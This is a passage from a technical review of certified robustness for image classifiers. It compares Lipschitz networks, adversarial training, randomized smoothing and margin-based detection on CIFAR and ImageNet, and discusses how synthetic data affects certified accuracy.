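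For ImageNet, Lai and colleagues added their changes to LiResNet one at a time. At 36/255, the new loss added 1.3 points, a length-preserving pooling layer added 0.5, and the BRO layers added another 0.5. Two million artificial images then added 3.1 points, more than the three design changes combined.

A diffusion model, the kind of image generator that turns random noise into a picture step by step, produces these extra images. The CIFAR-10 experiments added four million of them to the 50,000 real training images, and the CIFAR-100 experiments one million. The gains in certified accuracy, in percentage points, were:

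| Network | Data | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | CIFAR-10 | 7.7 | 10.2 | 12.0 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | CIFAR-10 | 6.0 | 9.2 | 11.6 |
| BRONet | CIFAR-100 | 8.9 | 8.6 | 6.9 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | CIFAR-100 | 7.1 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| BRONet | ImageNet | 3.1 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

Brau and colleagues put the benefit of generated images at up to 8 points, but by these figures it can reach about 12. These gains are much larger than the 1.9-point difference between the best and worst layers in the swapping test. Generated images also narrow the gap between designs. On CIFAR-10 at 36/255, the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt leads BRONet by 2.6 points without them and by 0.9 with them.

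Large networks seem to need the additional data most. When trained only on the real CIFAR-10 images, increasing LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised its clean accuracy but lowered its certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small data set. With generated images added, a LipNeXt of 512 million parameters reached 92.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and certified accuracy of 81.7% at 36/255, 68.6% at 72/255 and 55.8% at 108/255.

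It is uncertain how far extra training data can raise certified accuracy. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024), cited by Brau and colleagues, found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% of certified accuracy. At that rate, four million generated images, which are more than six doublings, would add over 30 points, but BRONet gained 7.7. The two experiments differ in more than the number of images, but the gap suggests that a generated image helps much less than a new real one. Even at the higher rate, each further gain of the same size requires twice as many additional images as the one before.

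### Adversarial training

Adversarially trained networks and Lipschitz networks both make a prediction in a single run, but only Lipschitz networks come with a proof of robustness. Formal verification provides such proofs for networks that were not designed to have them, but it requires solving an optimisation problem for every image.

| Defence | Guarantee for one prediction | Cost of one prediction |
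|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | none | one run |
| Formal verification | certain, where the solver succeeds | one run and a solver |
| Randomized smoothing | holds with a chosen probability | hundreds to 100,000 runs |
| Lipschitz network | certain, apart from rounding errors | one run |

The best adversarially trained network that Brau and colleagues cite reaches 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Its training used 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. A scaling law fitted in the same work levels off near 90%, and reaching that accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many.

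It is tempting to set this 74% beside the 81.7% that LipNeXt certifies at 36/255 and to conclude that certified defences have overtaken empirical ones. But the attacks differ. In the benchmark behind the 74%, the attacker may change every colour value of the image by up to 8/255, a limit on the largest single change (the L∞ norm). A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 values, so the Euclidean length of such a perturbation can be as large as

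(8/255)·√3,072 ≈ 1.74,

about twelve times 36/255. In the other direction, a Euclidean certificate of 36/255 covers changes to all the values at once only if each is below about 0.65/255.

Neither set of perturbations contains the other. For example, an attack with a Euclidean limit of 36/255 can change a single colour value by 36 steps, which the limit of 8/255 forbids. The 74% is also an upper estimate of robustness, whereas the 81.7% is a lower estimate. A fair test would run the same attacks, with the same limits, on both networks and also report the Lipschitz network's certified accuracy. Among the flow-based experiments, the comparison by Sherry and colleagues is the closest to such a test, and adversarial training performed better in it.

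### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into a certifiable one by adding random noise to the image many times and taking a majority vote. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class, and p_B the probability for the runner-up. The certified radius is then

(σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.64. Brau and colleagues point out that this is a Lipschitz certificate too. Averaging over the noise makes Φ⁻¹(p) change at a rate of at most 1/σ, however steep the original classifier is, so the bound comes from the averaging and the layers need no constraints.

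Estimating p_A requires many runs of the network. Even if all n noisy copies receive the same class, a certificate that may be wrong with a probability of at most α can only guarantee that p_A is at least α^(1/n). For n = 1,000 and α = 0.001 this is 99.3%, which limits the radius to about 1.23 when σ = 0.5. With 100,000 runs, the limit rises to about 1.91. Prach and colleagues mention up to 100,000 runs for a single image, and Hu and colleagues note that most studies therefore test at most 1,000 images.

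Hu and colleagues also consider an error probability of 0.1% unacceptable where security is critical, and say that reducing it takes many more runs. With a unanimous vote, however, lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of runs needed for the same radius, because n grows with the logarithm of 1/α. The number of runs needed even at 0.1% is the more serious problem for a system that has to react within milliseconds.

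Randomised smoothing certifies far more ImageNet images at large radii than Lipschitz networks do. In 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues certified 71% of images at a radius of 0.5 by placing a denoising diffusion model in front of a large pretrained classifier. The Lipschitz network BRONet, trained with generated images, certifies 21.6% at the smaller radius of 108/255, or 0.42. At radius 1, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt certifies 22.4%, up from 14.2% for LiResNet. Part of the difference between the two approaches comes from the pretrained models that smoothing can use and Lipschitz networks cannot. For users who can accept slower predictions, smoothing is currently the stronger certified defence on ImageNet.

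### The cost in clean accuracy

Lipschitz networks misclassify many unaltered images. The best LipNeXt model classifies 57.0% of ImageNet images correctly, while good unconstrained networks exceed 80%. The constraint itself does not exclude any decision rule that an unconstrained network can learn, because scaling down a classifier's scores reduces its Lipschitz constant without changing its predictions. The accuracy gap must therefore come from the required margins, the architecture or the training.

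In two sets of ImageNet experiments with LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues trained one network for the radius 36/255 and another of the same size for the radius 1. Both are 1-Lipschitz, but the second has a clean accuracy of only 41.0%, 16 points lower than the first, which gives an idea of how much accuracy is lost by requiring larger margins. Slow optimisation also contributes to lower accuracy. Prach and colleagues observe in their technical appendix that the training loss of Lipschitz networks falls only logarithmically with the number of passes over the data, so training one to convergence is usually impractical. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy gap between Lipschitz and unconstrained networks has become small. LipNeXt reaches 92.7%, compared with 90.2% for the unconstrained network that Sherry and colleagues trained, though LipNeXt is much larger and was trained with millions of extra images.

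*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that leaves the classifier unchanged and rejects suspicious inputs. If an attack of size ε changes a correct prediction, the altered image lies within ε of the original, which the network classifies differently, so the altered image must have a small margin. If the network's Lipschitz constant is known, the system can catch every successful attack of that size by rejecting every input below the corresponding margin. This also rejects unaltered images with small margins.

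Zhang and colleagues estimate the Lipschitz constant of ordinary pretrained networks near each input. On a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, their detectors rejected every attack they tried, and the condition for a formal certificate held for 62% to 82% of those attacks. However, false alarms can make this approach impractical. At ε = 0.5, one detector also rejected 93.6% of unaltered images, or 32.2% when the classifier had been adversarially trained. Rejecting inputs instead of misclassifying them is more useful in a content filter with human reviewers than in a self-driving car.

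### Small radii and attacks outside the ball

The usual radii are small, and they become less meaningful as images grow. A perturbation of length 36/255 can change 1,296 colour values by one brightness step each, which is 0.7% of the values in a 256-by-256 photograph from Imagenette. CPL's certified accuracy of 82.4% on that dataset therefore covers only very slight changes. Even a perturbation of length 1, spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image, changes each value by about two thirds of a step.

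A more basic objection is that real attackers need not stay inside any such ball. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a sticker on a stop sign. If the sticker covers 20 by 20 pixels and changes each colour value there by half its range, the perturbation has a Euclidean length of about 17, far larger than any radius in this section. Their paper therefore makes no claim about attackers who exceed the stated Euclidean budget.

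A certificate for a small ball does not protect against stickers, and a network could become more robust within the ball without resisting stickers any better. The research can still fairly be defended on the grounds that robustness in the ball is a minimum requirement, since a classifier that changes its answer after an invisible perturbation is unlikely to deserve trust when someone applies a sticker.

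A stronger reply is that the method does not depend on Euclidean distance, because the proof of the certificate works for any distance in which one can bound how far the scores move. Celledoni and colleagues used weighted distances between images. Brau and colleagues describe a text classifier whose certificate counts edits, so a single run proves that changing up to a certain number of symbols cannot alter the prediction. An edit count describes something an attacker does, which a Euclidean radius in pixel space rarely does. For images, it is difficult to find a distance that is small for rotations, stickers and changes of lighting, large between different objects, and still simple enough to bound layer by layer. The convex potential construction relies on inner products, so it carries over to weighted Euclidean distances but not automatically to edit distances or the L∞ norm.
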